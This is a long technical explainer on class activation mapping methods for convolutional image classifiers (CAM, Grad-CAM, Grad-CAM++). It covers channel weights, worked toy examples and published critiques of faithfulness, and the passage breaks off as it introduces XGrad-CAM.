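# Class activation maps and channel importance: how channel-weighted explanations of convolutional networks work, and whether the weights reflect relevance

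## Channels, activation maps and the heat maps built from them

Class activation mapping is a family of methods for explaining the decisions of image classifiers. Given a photograph and a class, such as "dog", these methods produce a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the photograph that the score for "dog" supposedly depends on. They apply mainly to convolutional neural networks, which dominated computer vision for most of the 2010s. According to the chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, these networks remain a cornerstone of the field alongside the newer transformers. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) published the first method of the family in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that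 propose, refine or analyse such maps.

Most of these methods take the outputs of many small feature detectors inside the network, multiply each detector's output by a number that stands for its importance, and add up the results. Researchers have used at least half a dozen different quantities for that number. Depending on the quantity, a high value can mean that the detector mattered to the prediction or only that it was more active than usual.

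### From the image to the activation maps

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small block of learned numbers. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a set of Stanford course slides (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), uses the example of a 32 × 32 pixel image and a 5 × 5 × 3 filter. The layer lays the filter over one 5 × 5 patch, multiplies each of the patch's 75 values by the matching number in the filter, and adds up the products plus a constant. A large total means that the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The layer then moves the filter one pixel at a time and repeats the calculation at each position. A filter five pixels wide fits into 32 pixels at 28 places in each direction, so this produces a 28 × 28 grid of numbers.

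That grid is an activation map. Six filters produce six maps, which form a 6 × 28 × 28 stack. Each filter in the layer is a channel, and A_k denotes the activation map that channel k produces for one image. A filter uses the same numbers at every position of the image, so moving an object in the image moves the response in the map. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat each map as a record of where one visual pattern is present.

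After the multiplication and adding, the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative value with zero. The next convolutional layer then works on the stack of maps as the first one worked on the colours. In the Stanford example, its filters measure 5 × 5 × 6 because they span all six maps, and ten of them produce ten maps of 24 × 24. A channel in the second layer thus detects combinations of first-layer patterns. Li and colleagues note that first-layer filters often detect edges at some angle or opposing colours, while deeper ones tend to detect larger structures such as eyes or letters. Nobody specifies these patterns in advance. Training adjusts the filters until the classifications come out right, and a channel need not correspond to anything that has a name.

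Many networks shrink their maps between convolutions by pooling, which replaces each small block of a map with a single number. The slides give a 4 × 4 map with the rows 1 1 2 4, 5 6 7 8, 3 2 1 0 and 1 2 3 4. Max pooling keeps the largest value of each 2 × 2 block, which gives the rows 6 8 and 3 4. Average pooling would give the rows 3.25 5.25 and 2 2. Global average pooling, the extreme case, replaces the entire map with its mean, here 3.125. This mean is the channel's pooled activation, which measures how much of the pattern the image contains but not where the pattern appears.

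Values in deeper layers also depend on a larger part of the image, called their receptive field. With K × K filters and no pooling, the receptive field after L layers is a square 1 + L(K − 1) pixels wide, so ten layers of 3 × 3 filters give a width of 21 pixels. Pooling is meant to widen the field, and does so much faster. Dive into Deep Learning's *Pooling* explains that a question like "does it contain a cat?" concerns the whole image, so the units of the final layer should be sensitive to all of it.

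### From the activation maps to the class score

A class activation method uses the activation maps of one convolutional layer, called the target layer. The rest of the network, called the head, turns these maps into one raw number per class, the class score or logit. The head may be one global average pooling followed by a weighted sum, or it may be several further layers. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

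Explanations usually concern the score rather than the probability. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), the most widely used method of the family, uses the score before softmax. This matters because the probability of "dog" can rise when the score for "cat" falls, even if the evidence for a dog hasn't changed.

The gradient of a class score with respect to an activation measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in that activation. If raising the activation from 2.00 to 2.01 raises the score from 5.00 to 5.03, the gradient is about 3. One backward pass computes the gradients for every position of every map, which takes little computation. Gradients are less reliable for predicting the effect of large changes. If the head were linear, lowering the activation from 2 to 0 would lower the score by 6, but heads with several layers are generally nonlinear, so the actual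 drop may be larger, smaller or zero.

Nearly all methods use the last convolutional layer as their target because, as Selvaraju and colleagues expect, it should offer the best compromise between abstract content and position. Earlier layers preserve position precisely but detect edges and textures that many classes share. When the group applied Grad-CAM to shallower layers, its maps discriminated between classes markedly less well. Later layers, where every output depends on every input, no longer keep a grid. The last convolutional maps are coarse, measuring 14 × 14 in VGG and only 7 × 7 in GoogLeNet, two standard networks of the time. Zhou and colleagues removed several of GoogLeNet's late layers to get back to 14 × 14 because a finer grid located objects better.

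### The common formula

With the target layer chosen, the methods share one recipe, which Eshghi and colleagues also give as the common form of the family:

heat map(x, y) = ReLU( Σ_k w_k · A_k(x, y) )

Here w_k is the channel weight, a single number for channel k and the class in question. At each position, the method multiplies every channel's activation by that channel's weight and adds the results across all channels. The target layer in Zhou and colleagues' networks had 1,024 channels, so on a 14 × 14 grid the formula reduces about 200,000 activations to 196 numbers.

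The original method had no ReLU. Selvaraju and colleagues added it because they wanted only features with a positive influence on the class, and they report that without it the maps sometimes highlighted more than the intended class. They apply it after summing the channels, so if one channel adds 6 at some position and another subtracts 4, the map shows 2 and doesn't indicate that the evidence was mixed.

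What remains is presentation. The method enlarges the small grid to the size of the photograph, commonly by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest grid cells. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, each cell of a 14 × 14 map has to cover a square of 16 × 16. The method also normalises the map, typically dividing it by its largest value so that the brightest point equals 1, and lays it over the photograph in colour. (Some authors enlarge the activation maps first and add them up afterwards. Since interpolation is itself a weighted average, the order makes no difference except where the ReLU cuts something off.)

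Doubling all the weights doubles the map, but normalisation divides the factor of two back out, so the weights affect the heat map only through their proportions to one another. Normalisation also gives a class with barely any support in the image a peak as bright as that of a class with overwhelming support, so comparing how red two heat maps are makes little sense.

Once the layer is chosen, the activation maps depend only on the image and the network, not on the explanation method or the class. Two methods that give each channel one weight, applied to the same layer of the same network with the same photograph, can therefore differ only in the weights. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025), on the classification of radar images, treats the weight as an exchangeable part that "can be obtained by any CAM method". Everything specific to a class also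 comes from the weights. Zhou and colleagues show a photograph of a domed building for which the heat map for "dome" highlights the round upper part and the heat map for "palace" highlights the flat part below, though both are weighted sums of the same activation maps.

### What users read off the map, and what has to hold

In *Interpretability*, a lecture at the University of Washington, Krishna and Kamath (2026) give the standard reading of Grad-CAM, which is that it highlights the regions that most influenced the prediction. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) rely on that reading in *AgroVisNet*. They built a small network that diagnoses diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd from photographs taken in Bangladesh, and they use Grad-CAM to argue that its predictions rest on the diseased parts of the leaf and not on the background. This check is useful because a network that told the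 diseases apart by the soil behind the leaves could do well on their test pictures and fail on someone else's, and its test accuracy would not reveal the problem. They expect such a network's heat maps to highlight areas away from the lesion.

A heat map that highlights the lesion is plausible, in that an agronomist would have pointed to the same spot, but it may not be faithful, meaning that it agrees with what the network actually computes. The formula gives a faithful map only if two conditions hold. First, the channel weight must express relevance, which is how much the network's use of that channel on this image affects the score. Second, the weight must be right for every position in the map, because the formula applies the same weight everywhere. Suppose a channel responds to fur and is active both on a dog and on a rug in the corner. A single weight highlights both places in proportion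 to the activation, even if the head uses only the fur in the middle of the picture. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) addresses this second condition. It argues that a channel weight ignores where within a map the discriminative information lies, and it combines the weight with the positive gradient and the local contrast at each position. Methods like this one depart from the common formula because they no longer assign one number per channel.

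Enlarging the map also assumes that each grid cell depends on the pixels beneath it. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tested this by altering an image step by step until the activations at one cell approached zero, and recording which pixels had to change. In ResNet101, a deep network with a 7 × 7 grid, some cells of a bear photograph depended on a compact part such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the scenery around it. In the deeper of their face-recognition networks, cells in the top row depended on the middle of the face. Their illustrations cover only one photograph of each kind, which is weak support for their conclusion that the whole family of methods is unreliable. But little more evidence is needed to show that a cell can depend on pixels elsewhere in the image, because receptive fields grow quickly with depth. Better channel weights would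 not fix this problem, since it affects all weightings equally.

In *Introduction to Computer Vision*, Birchfield (2026) trained a small network to separate cats from automobiles on pictures where a white square in one corner marked the automobiles. The network learned the square, and on test images that contained it the Grad-CAM peak always fell in that corner, as Mandal and colleagues would hope. But the peak also fell there on 92% of the test images without a square. Birchfield counts this in the method's favour, since the network still depended on the corner. The reading becomes doubtful for a user who sees only one of those images, because they would look in the corner for something that had produced the classification and find no square.

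### Six meanings of importance

Zhou and colleagues italicize the word "importance" when they describe what the channel weight measures, and Selvaraju and colleagues put it in quotation marks. This caution was sensible because the word can refer to at least six quantities.

The readout weight is the number by which the network's final layer multiplies a channel's pooled activation to compute the class score. The original class activation maps use it directly. Grad-CAM uses the averaged gradient, which is the mean over all positions of the score's sensitivity to the channel's activations. The removal effect, used in Ablation-CAM, is the drop in the score from switching the channel off. Score-CAM conversely keeps mainly the parts of the image where the channel is active and uses the resulting score. A channel's share of the score is its portion when a method divides the score among all channels,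 whether by a rule from game theory (which LIFT-CAM approximates) or by passing the score back through the network layer by layer (Relevance-CAM). The activation level is how strongly the channel responds to this image, perhaps compared with its own average over a dataset. Eigen-CAM comes close to this meaning, since it works from the main patterns in the activations and doesn't use the class. Association with the class is how much more a channel responds to images of that class than to others.

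These quantities differ in type. A readout weight is the same for every image, an activation level is the same for every class, and an association describes a dataset rather than a single prediction. Eshghi and colleagues warn that gradients measure local sensitivity, which may differ from causal contribution. The readout weight and the gradient are rates per unit of activation, whereas a removal effect already includes how active the channel was. The formula nevertheless multiplies all three by A_k. In a network that recognises cows by their heads, a channel that responds to grass may be strongly active in nearly every photograph of a cow, and so closely associated with the class, while its readout weight for "cow" is close to zero.

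## The readout weight: class activation mapping

The readout weight is the oldest of these channel weights and the easiest to justify. Zhou and colleagues built networks whose head consists of global average pooling and a single layer of weights, and reused those weights for the heat map. Because this head only averages, multiplies and adds, the heat map divides the entire class score among the grid positions.

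### From the score to the map

Let N be the number of positions in the grid, F_k the pooled activation of channel k, and w_k^c the weight that the final layer gives channel k for class c. Pooling computes

F_k = (1/N) Σ_{x,y} A_k(x, y)

and the final layer computes the class score from these averages:

S_c = Σ_k w_k^c · F_k

Writing out F_k in the score gives a double sum, over channels and over positions:

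S_c = (1/N) Σ_k Σ_{x,y} w_k^c · A_k(x, y)

The order of addition makes no difference to the total. One can therefore add up the channels at each position first, and the positions afterwards:

S_c = (1/N) Σ_{x,y} M_c(x, y), with M_c(x, y) = Σ_k w_k^c · A_k(x, y)

The class activation map M_c is the common formula with the readout weight as the channel weight and without the ReLU. Its average over all positions is the class score. Zhou and colleagues define F_k as a sum rather than a mean, so the values of their map add up to the score. The map has the same shape either way.

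Final layers usually also add a constant, the bias, to each class score. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero and report that this has little or no effect on accuracy. The derivation also works with the bias included. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, adds the bias to the map at every position, which shifts the map's average by the same amount, so the map still averages to the score.

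A toy network with four channels and a 2 × 2 grid makes the arithmetic easy to follow, and we can reuse it for the other definitions of importance.

| Channel | Activation map (top row / bottom row) | Pooled activation | Readout weight | Weight × pooled activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 0 / 0 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 3 / 3 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 0 / 0 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0 0 / 8 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

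The last column adds up to the class score, 3. At the top left position of the map, channel 1 adds 2 × 4 = 8 and channel 2 adds 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which makes 9.5. At the bottom right, channel 2 again adds 1.5, channel 3 subtracts 2, and channel 4 adds nothing despite its activation of 8, which makes −0.5. The rows of the full map are (9.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −0.5). Its values add up to 12, so their average is 3, equal to the class score. A ReLU would turn the −0.5 into 0 and raise the average to 3.125, so the later practice of cutting off negative values breaks this equality.

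### Weight and contribution

The readout weight is only a rate. What a channel adds to the score of a particular image is its contribution, the product in the last column of the table. Channel 2 has a quarter of channel 1's weight but three quarters of its contribution (1.5 against 2), because its pooled activation is three times as high. (These contributions take an activation of zero as the reference value; other reference values, such as a channel's average over a dataset, give other contributions.)

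The difference between weight and contribution matters when ranking channels. Zhou and colleagues ranked them by weight alone to find the most important detectors for each class. For "living room", the top channels respond to sofas, tables and fireplaces. This ranking describes the class in general, but a fireplace detector keeps its high weight even in a living room without a fireplace, where it contributes almost nothing. In the four-channel example, channel 3 ranks above channel 2 by size of weight but well below it by size of contribution.

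Another weakness of comparing weights between channels is that the weights depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose someone divides all the numbers in channel 2's filter by four, including the added constant, and multiplies the channel's readout weight for every class by four. Its activation map now holds 0.75 everywhere instead of 3, and its weight is 2 instead of 0.5. The class scores and heat map stay the same for every image. Channel 2 now has the same weight as channel 1, even though its contribution is still 1.5.

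A heat map doesn't display contributions very well either. Channel 2 supplies half of the score, but it is equally active everywhere, so it raises all four positions by the same 1.5. The map shows a bright corner, produced almost entirely by channel 1, on a faint, even background, so a viewer can't tell how much channel 2 contributes.

### What exactness costs

Few networks had such a simple head in 2015. AlexNet and VGG ended in several fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input and a ReLU follows each layer but the last. Zhou and colleagues replaced these layers with a new convolutional layer, pooling and a single final layer, then trained the altered networks further on 1.3 million images. They report a 1–2% loss in accuracy in most cases, which fits the top-5 error, the share of images for which the right class isn't among the network's five best guesses. The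 top-1 error, which counts only the best guess, rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet. AlexNet had the largest increase, from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two more convolutional layers reduced its error to 44.9%. When a network has to be altered in this way, the method explains the altered and somewhat less accurate network, not the original.

Many current networks no longer have this drawback. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) notes that pooling just before the classifier has become standard in ResNet, EfficientNet and even the Swin Transformer. Karjauv applies the final layer of such networks separately at each grid position, without modifying the networks. The average of the results is exactly the network's original score.

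The equality still requires a linear head. For example, suppose that a head computes max(0, F_1 − F_2) and an image has only two positions. Channel 1 has activation 2 at the first position and 0 at the second, and channel 2 has the reverse. Both pooled activations are 1, so the head outputs 0. Applied to each position separately, however, it outputs 2 and 0, which average to 1. Karjauv compared a ResNet-18 with the usual single-layer head to one with a three-layer head. Their accuracy was nearly the same (70.5% and 71.4%), but the single-layer head chose the correct class for 52.8% of the grid cells on the object, and the three-layer head for only 16.3%. Karjauv suggests that the deeper head may use combinations of cues that come together only after pooling. Grad-CAM extends class activation mapping to such heads by using averaged gradients as weights, which in general makes the map an approximation.

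Even where the equality holds, a grid cell can depend on pixels elsewhere in the image, and this effect is strong in transformers. Karjauv looked for cells outside the object's bounding box where the Swin Transformer still predicted the object's class, and found at least one in 89.2% of images. After Karjauv covered the object, the figure fell to 35.8%. Many of those background cells must have carried information from the object, as expected, since a transformer passes information between distant parts of the image. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the figure fell only from 34.5% to 28.7%.

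### The localisation test

Zhou and colleagues tested their maps by using them to locate objects. They kept the part of each map above 20% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected patch. In the ImageNet localisation challenge, a network can give five answers per image, and an answer is correct if it names the right class and its box sufficiently overlaps one drawn by a person. The altered GoogLeNet, trained without boxes, failed on 42.9% of the test images, or 37.1% with a more elaborate rule for choosing boxes. An AlexNet trained on boxes failed on 34.2%. The altered GoogLeNet's result was remarkable at the time, but AlexNet was the weaker architecture, and a GoogLeNet trained on boxes failed on only 26.7%.

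The test measures how well a map finds objects, not how faithful it is. If a network recognises ducks by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water and gets the box wrong. An unfaithful map can also locate objects well. Cai took a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog and computed maps for "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid that the network considered the least likely class. Several later methods still highlighted the animals, which explains nothing about the orchid's score. The case for the readout weight as an explanation therefore rests on the derivation rather than on localisation results.

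### A change that leaves every prediction the same

The derivation guarantees that the map averages to the class score, but not that the score is the right quantity to explain. In the four-channel example, suppose someone adds 1 to every class's weight on channel 4. The channel's pooled activation is 4, so every class score rises by 4, and the one in the example goes from 3 to 7. The probabilities don't change, because adding 4 to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same number, *e*⁴. The probabilities for any other image don't change either, because the amount added may vary between images but is the same for every class.

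But the heat map now has the rows 9.5 1.5 and 9.5 7.5. The bottom left position, which was faint, is now as bright as the top left. The new map is also exact, because its average and the new score are both 7. Two networks that give the same answer to every image can therefore have different, equally exact maps.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did this to a VGG19. They summed the activations of all channels in the top left cell of its last pooling layer and added 10 times that sum to every class score. The network's probabilities didn't change, but the Grad-CAM map for "soccer ball", which had marked the ball, now marked the top left corner. So did the maps for a maze and for a dog in another photograph. These three maps are only illustrations, but the algebra holds for any image. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the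 Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, state more generally that adding the same function of the image to every score doesn't change the probabilities. They conclude that individual scores are "meaningless on their own".

That goes a little too far. In networks that answer yes or no for each class separately, each score determines its own probability, so there is no such freedom. Ordinary training is also unlikely to produce a large shift in a head with a single layer. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive that the gradient of the usual training loss with respect to a class score is the predicted probability minus the target. These differences add up to zero over all classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of a channel's readout weights over the classes. The sum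 keeps its random starting value unless weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pulls it towards zero.

### Explaining a score and explaining a choice

Even without any shift, a map of one class's score may not explain why the network scored that class above another. Suppose the class in the example is "dog" and the only other class is "cat", with readout weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 0 for the four channels. The score for "cat" is 2, and its map has the rows 1.5 1.5 and 1.5 3.5. Subtracting this map from the map for "dog" gives the rows 8 0 and 0 −4. These values average 1, which is how much higher the score for "dog" is than the score for "cat".

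Channel 2 drops out of this difference map because it contributes equally to "dog" and "cat". The shift on channel 4 also drops out, since it raises both maps equally. Whether channel 2 is important therefore depends on the question, since it supplies half of the "dog" score of 3 but is irrelevant to the choice between the two animals.

With a thousand classes there are many possible differences. One way to combine them is to explain the probability instead of the score. Cai shows that when Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the probability, its map before the ReLU is

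p_c · Σ_{k≠c} p_k · (M_c − M_k)

where p_c is the probability of the class in question, the sum now runs over the other classes k, and M stands for the maps that the method gives for the scores. Likely rivals thus count for more than unlikely ones. In the cat and dog example, "dog" has a probability of 0.73, so the formula multiplies the difference map by 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.2, and normalisation removes that factor again. But this map no longer divides up the quantity that it explains, because its values average 0.2 and not 0.73. It shows how sensitive the probability is to each channel's activation. The plain difference between two maps is still exact, for the difference between two scores.

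Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, tested an equivalent method that Wang and Wang proposed in 2022. It subtracts a weighted average of all the other classes' maps from the map of one class. They used a VGG-16 trained to distinguish 200 species of birds, and selected photographs for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. They blurred everything except the regions that a map marked as favouring this runner-up. Counting only the top two species, the runner-up's average probability rose from 0.29 to 0.46 with ordinary Grad-CAM maps and to 0.76 with contrastive ones. The contrastive maps had an advantage in this test because they are designed to explain probabilities. In another experiment, the group changed pixels according to either gradients of the score or contrastive gradients. The score gradients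 mainly raised the score, while the contrastive gradients raised the probability and the accuracy.

Lerma and Lucas generally favour the probability, except for methods such as Grad-CAM, whose gradients tend to vanish when the network is very confident. Cai gives an example in which ResNet-18 assigns "axolotl" a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. All the other p_k in the formula are then practically zero, and the map vanishes. Normalisation would restore it in exact arithmetic, but in the usual 32-bit arithmetic such a probability rounds to 1. The map of the score doesn't vanish for the axolotl. However, in the photograph of the tiger cat and the boxer, the score's map for "tiger cat" also highlights the boxer, which the probability's map doesn't.

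Cai's answer is to use both. The ReST function (for "residual softmax target-class") is the class score plus the logarithm of the class probability, and its map is

M_c + Σ_{k≠c} p_k · (M_c − M_k)

The first term remains when the network is certain, and the second reduces what the class shares with competing classes. The balance between them depends on the network's confidence. At a probability of 0.73, the difference map has a weight of only 0.27, and for the axolotl, ReST just gives the map of the score.

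Cai compared the three options on ResNet-18 with the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. When only the highlighted part of an image was kept, the probability of the predicted class fell by an average of 30.2% with maps of the score, 32.6% with maps of the probability, and 18.7% with ReST. When the highlighted part was removed instead, it fell by 42.2%, 38.9% and 51.9%, respectively. ReST had the best result in both tests, but its maps also had about 40% more total brightness than the maps of the score. A larger highlighted area preserves more of the image in the first test and deletes more of it in the second, so size alone should account for some of the improvement. On a combined measure that penalises large maps, the score did slightly better than ReST (77.8 against 77.2). ReST also doesn't remove the softmax shift, because M_c is still one of its terms. In the four-channel example, adding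 1 to every class's weight on channel 4 still raises both positions in the bottom row by 8.

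## The averaged gradient: Grad-CAM and its approximations

In a network such as VGG, several layers lie between the activation maps and the class score, so there is no readout weight to reuse. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to explain such networks as they are, without the retraining that had lowered accuracy somewhat in Zhou and colleagues' work. Grad-CAM therefore uses the gradient of the class score, which exists for any differentiable head.

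### The algorithm

Grad-CAM first runs the network on the photograph and stores the activation maps of the target layer. It then computes the gradients with a backward pass, which starts at the output with the value 1 for the class in question and 0 for every other class. The channel weight is the mean of a channel's gradients over the N positions:

α_k^c = (1/N) Σ_{x,y} ∂S_c/∂A_k(x, y)

The rest is the common formula, including the ReLU.

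S_c does not have to be the score of an image class. Selvaraju and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to networks that write captions or answer questions about pictures. When a network was asked what colour a fire hydrant was, the map for the answer "red" marked the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" marked its yellow cap.

### When the weights equal the readout weights

Suppose that the head consists of global average pooling and a linear layer. Raising one activation of channel k by a small amount d raises the pooled activation by d/N, and so raises the class score by w_k^c · d/N. The gradient is therefore w_k^c/N at every position and for every image. The mean of N equal numbers is that same number:

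α_k^c = w_k^c / N

Normalisation removes the factor 1/N, so the two methods give the same map apart from the ReLU. (The main text of the Grad-CAM paper equates the two weights outright. Its appendix mentions the factor, as does the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023).)

In the four-channel example, N is 4, so the readout weights 2, 0.5, −1 and 0 become 0.5, 0.125, −0.25 and 0. Before the ReLU, the map's rows are (2.375, 0.375) and (0.375, −0.125). These values are a quarter of the earlier ones, so they add up to the class score of 3 instead of averaging to it.

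For ResNet and other networks that pool just before a linear classifier, Grad-CAM on the last convolutional layer is thus the same as class activation mapping. Grad-CAM treats the head as linear, averages the gradient over positions, and discards negative totals. These three approximations matter when the head has more layers, as in VGG, or when the user chooses an earlier target layer.

### Treating the head as linear

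With a nonlinear head, the gradient differs from image to image. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) derives the channel weight for a head made of fully connected layers with ReLUs. Each path from an activation to the score runs through one unit per layer, and it contributes to the gradient only if every unit along it has a positive input. Multiplying the head's weights along each contributing path and adding up the products gives the gradient. The image affects the gradient only by determining which units have positive inputs.

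As long as no unit switches on or off, the score is an exactly linear function of the activations. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, prove the following equation for networks whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU:

S_c = Σ_k Σ_{x,y} g_k(x, y) · A_k(x, y) + ε

Here g_k(x, y) is the score's gradient with respect to channel k at position (x, y), and ε is the sum of the constants added by the layers of the head, each multiplied by the score's gradient where it is added. The equation holds for the given image, but it can't be used to predict the effect of setting a channel to zero, because that could switch other units on or off and change the gradients.

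A head with a single input shows the problem. Let the score be 1 − ReLU(1 − a), where a is the activation. The score rises with a until a reaches 1, then stays at 1. This might happen in a network where a certain amount of fur is enough to recognise a dog.

| Activation a | Score | Gradient | Gradient × activation | Drop in score when a is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
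| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At an activation of 0.5, the gradient correctly predicts the effect of removing the channel. At 2, the gradient is zero, so the channel disappears from the heat map, although removing it would lower the score from 1 to 0. This is called saturation. The equation of Fu and colleagues still holds, but the entire score is now in ε, which no heat map displays. The second and third derivatives are also zero at 2, so adding higher derivatives to the formula would not reveal the drop.

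The first row shows the opposite problem. The gradient is steep, but the channel is inactive and contributes nothing, like the fireplace detector in a living room without a fireplace. This doesn't affect the heat map, but ranking channels by weight would place this channel above the saturated one, on which the whole score depends.

*Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) addresses saturation with integrated gradients, a technique that averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one. In the example, as the activation rises from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by the activation of 2 gives 1, the correct drop. Ablation-CAM avoids the gradient by switching channels off and measuring how the class score changes.

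### Averaging over positions and discarding negative values

The second approximation replaces a channel's N gradients with their mean. The map can then highlight places that the head does not use, as in the earlier example of the dog and the rug.

The final ReLU removes evidence against the class. In the four-channel example, it turns the −0.125 at the bottom right into 0, so that position looks the same as one with no evidence for or against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues justify this by arguing that negative positions probably belong to other classes. They also describe a way to recover the negative evidence, called counterfactual explanation, which reverses the sign of every gradient and computes the map again. In the example, this second map has 0.125 at the bottom right and zeros elsewhere.

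In Grad-CAM's localisation test, the top-1 error was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. Some of this gap may come from the box-drawing method, which enclosed everything above 15% of the map's maximum. Rescaling a map with negative values so that its lowest value becomes 0 can lift places without any evidence above that threshold.

A more basic difficulty is that the line between evidence for and against a class is partly arbitrary. Suppose we add 1 to every class's readout weight on channel 3. As with the earlier shift on channel 4, all probabilities stay the same. But the weight for "dog" rises from −1 to 0, and the bottom right position rises from −0.125 to 0.375, so the evidence against "dog" disappears. Negative values have a clear meaning only in a comparison between classes. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) objects to Grad-CAM on similar grounds, but part of its argument fails because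 it states that the gradient of one class's score is minus the sum of the other classes' gradients, which is true of probabilities but not of scores.

### Grad-CAM++

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) argues that averaging the gradient puts small objects at a disadvantage. Its example is a grid of 80 positions with three channels, active at 15, 4 and 2 positions. Each channel's activation and gradient are both 1 where it is active and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM then gives the channels weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest object almost disappears from the map, even though the score is equally sensitive to each active position.

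This can't happen with pooling and a linear head, where the gradient is the same at active and inactive positions. It is more plausible in the VGG-16 they used, where a max pooling layer follows the last convolution and passes the gradient only to the largest activation in each block.

Their solution is to give each position its own coefficient a_k(x, y) and to count only positive gradients:

weight of channel k = Σ_{x,y} a_k(x, y) · ReLU(∂Y/∂A_k(x, y))

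Y is the quantity to be explained. To find the coefficients, they require that the weights reproduce Y when one multiplies each by the sum of its channel's activations and adds up the results. They then differentiate this condition twice with respect to a single activation and solve for the coefficient:

a = Y″ / (2Y″ + Y‴ · ΣA)

Y″ and Y‴ are the second and third derivatives, and ΣA is the sum of the channel's activations. Computing such derivatives is usually expensive. With a ReLU head and the class score as Y, they are also useless, since both are zero and the formula becomes 0/0. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore set Y = exp(S_c). If g is the ordinary gradient of the score, the second derivative is now exp(S_c) · g² and the third is exp(S_c) · g³. The exponential cancels, which leaves

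a = 1 / (2 + g · ΣA)

wherever g isn't zero. One backward pass is enough to compute this.

In the four-channel example, channel 1 has a gradient of 0.5 and activations that add up to 4, so its coefficient is 1/(2 + 2) = 0.25. Its weight is 4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5, leaving out the factor exp(S_c), which all channels share. Channel 2 has a coefficient of 1/3.5 and a weight of 0.143. Channel 3 has a weight of 0 because its gradient is negative. The normalised map has rows (1, 0.18) and (0.18, 0.18), whereas Grad-CAM gives (1, 0.16) and (0.16, 0). Grad-CAM++ therefore differs from the readout weights even where they are exact, and it highlights the bottom-right position, where the channels together lower the score.

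Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, find several errors in the derivation. The condition gives only one equation per class for a very large number of coefficients, so it can't determine them. The derivation also treats the coefficients as constants, although they depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving αx = x² by differentiating both sides and concluding that α = 2x, when the answer is α = x. Finally, the choice of exponential is arbitrary, because exp(2S_c) would work just as well and would give different coefficients. In the example, the weights don't reproduce Y as the derivation requires. Multiplied by the sums of the activations, they come to 3.7 times Y, or 2.4 times Y without the ReLU, which the derivation leaves out.

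In practice the coefficients hardly matter. Lerma and Lucas found that most of them lay between about 0.48 and 0.53 for one image in a VGG16, and 10,000 further images also gave values near one half. The coefficients are close to one half because g · ΣA is roughly the channel's contribution to the score, which is small when hundreds of channels share the score. Grad-CAM++ is then nearly the same as Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero. The exceptions occur when g · ΣA is near −2, where the denominator approaches zero. The most extreme coefficients in the 10,000 images were about −1.4 million and 560,000, which have no sensible interpretation.

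The original experiments nevertheless favoured the new method. Chattopadhyay and colleagues multiplied each ImageNet validation image by its heat map, which darkens everything the map doesn't highlight, and gave the result to VGG-16. The probability of the predicted class fell by an average of 36.8% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.6% with Grad-CAM. They also showed pairs of maps for 250 images to 13 people with no background in the field and asked which map described the object better. Grad-CAM++ won the equivalent of 110 images and Grad-CAM 56, and the rest were tied.

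Most of these images contain a single object, so a method can do well by highlighting it whatever the class. Fu and colleagues used 100 photographs that each contained objects of exactly two classes. Five people looked at visualisations for one class at a time and said which class they saw; they could also answer "both" or "none". They were right about 71% of the time with Grad-CAM and 31% with Grad-CAM++. This is to be expected, since Grad-CAM++ has no negative weights and so can't subtract a channel that is evidence for the other class. The advantage of Grad-CAM++ on single objects also depends on the network. In Cai's comparison on ResNet-18, the average drop was 19.9% with Grad-CAM++ and 18.7% with Grad-CAM.

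### XGrad-CAM

Fu and colleagues start from what a channel weight should achieve. Their method, XGrad-CAM, aims to satisfy two axioms:

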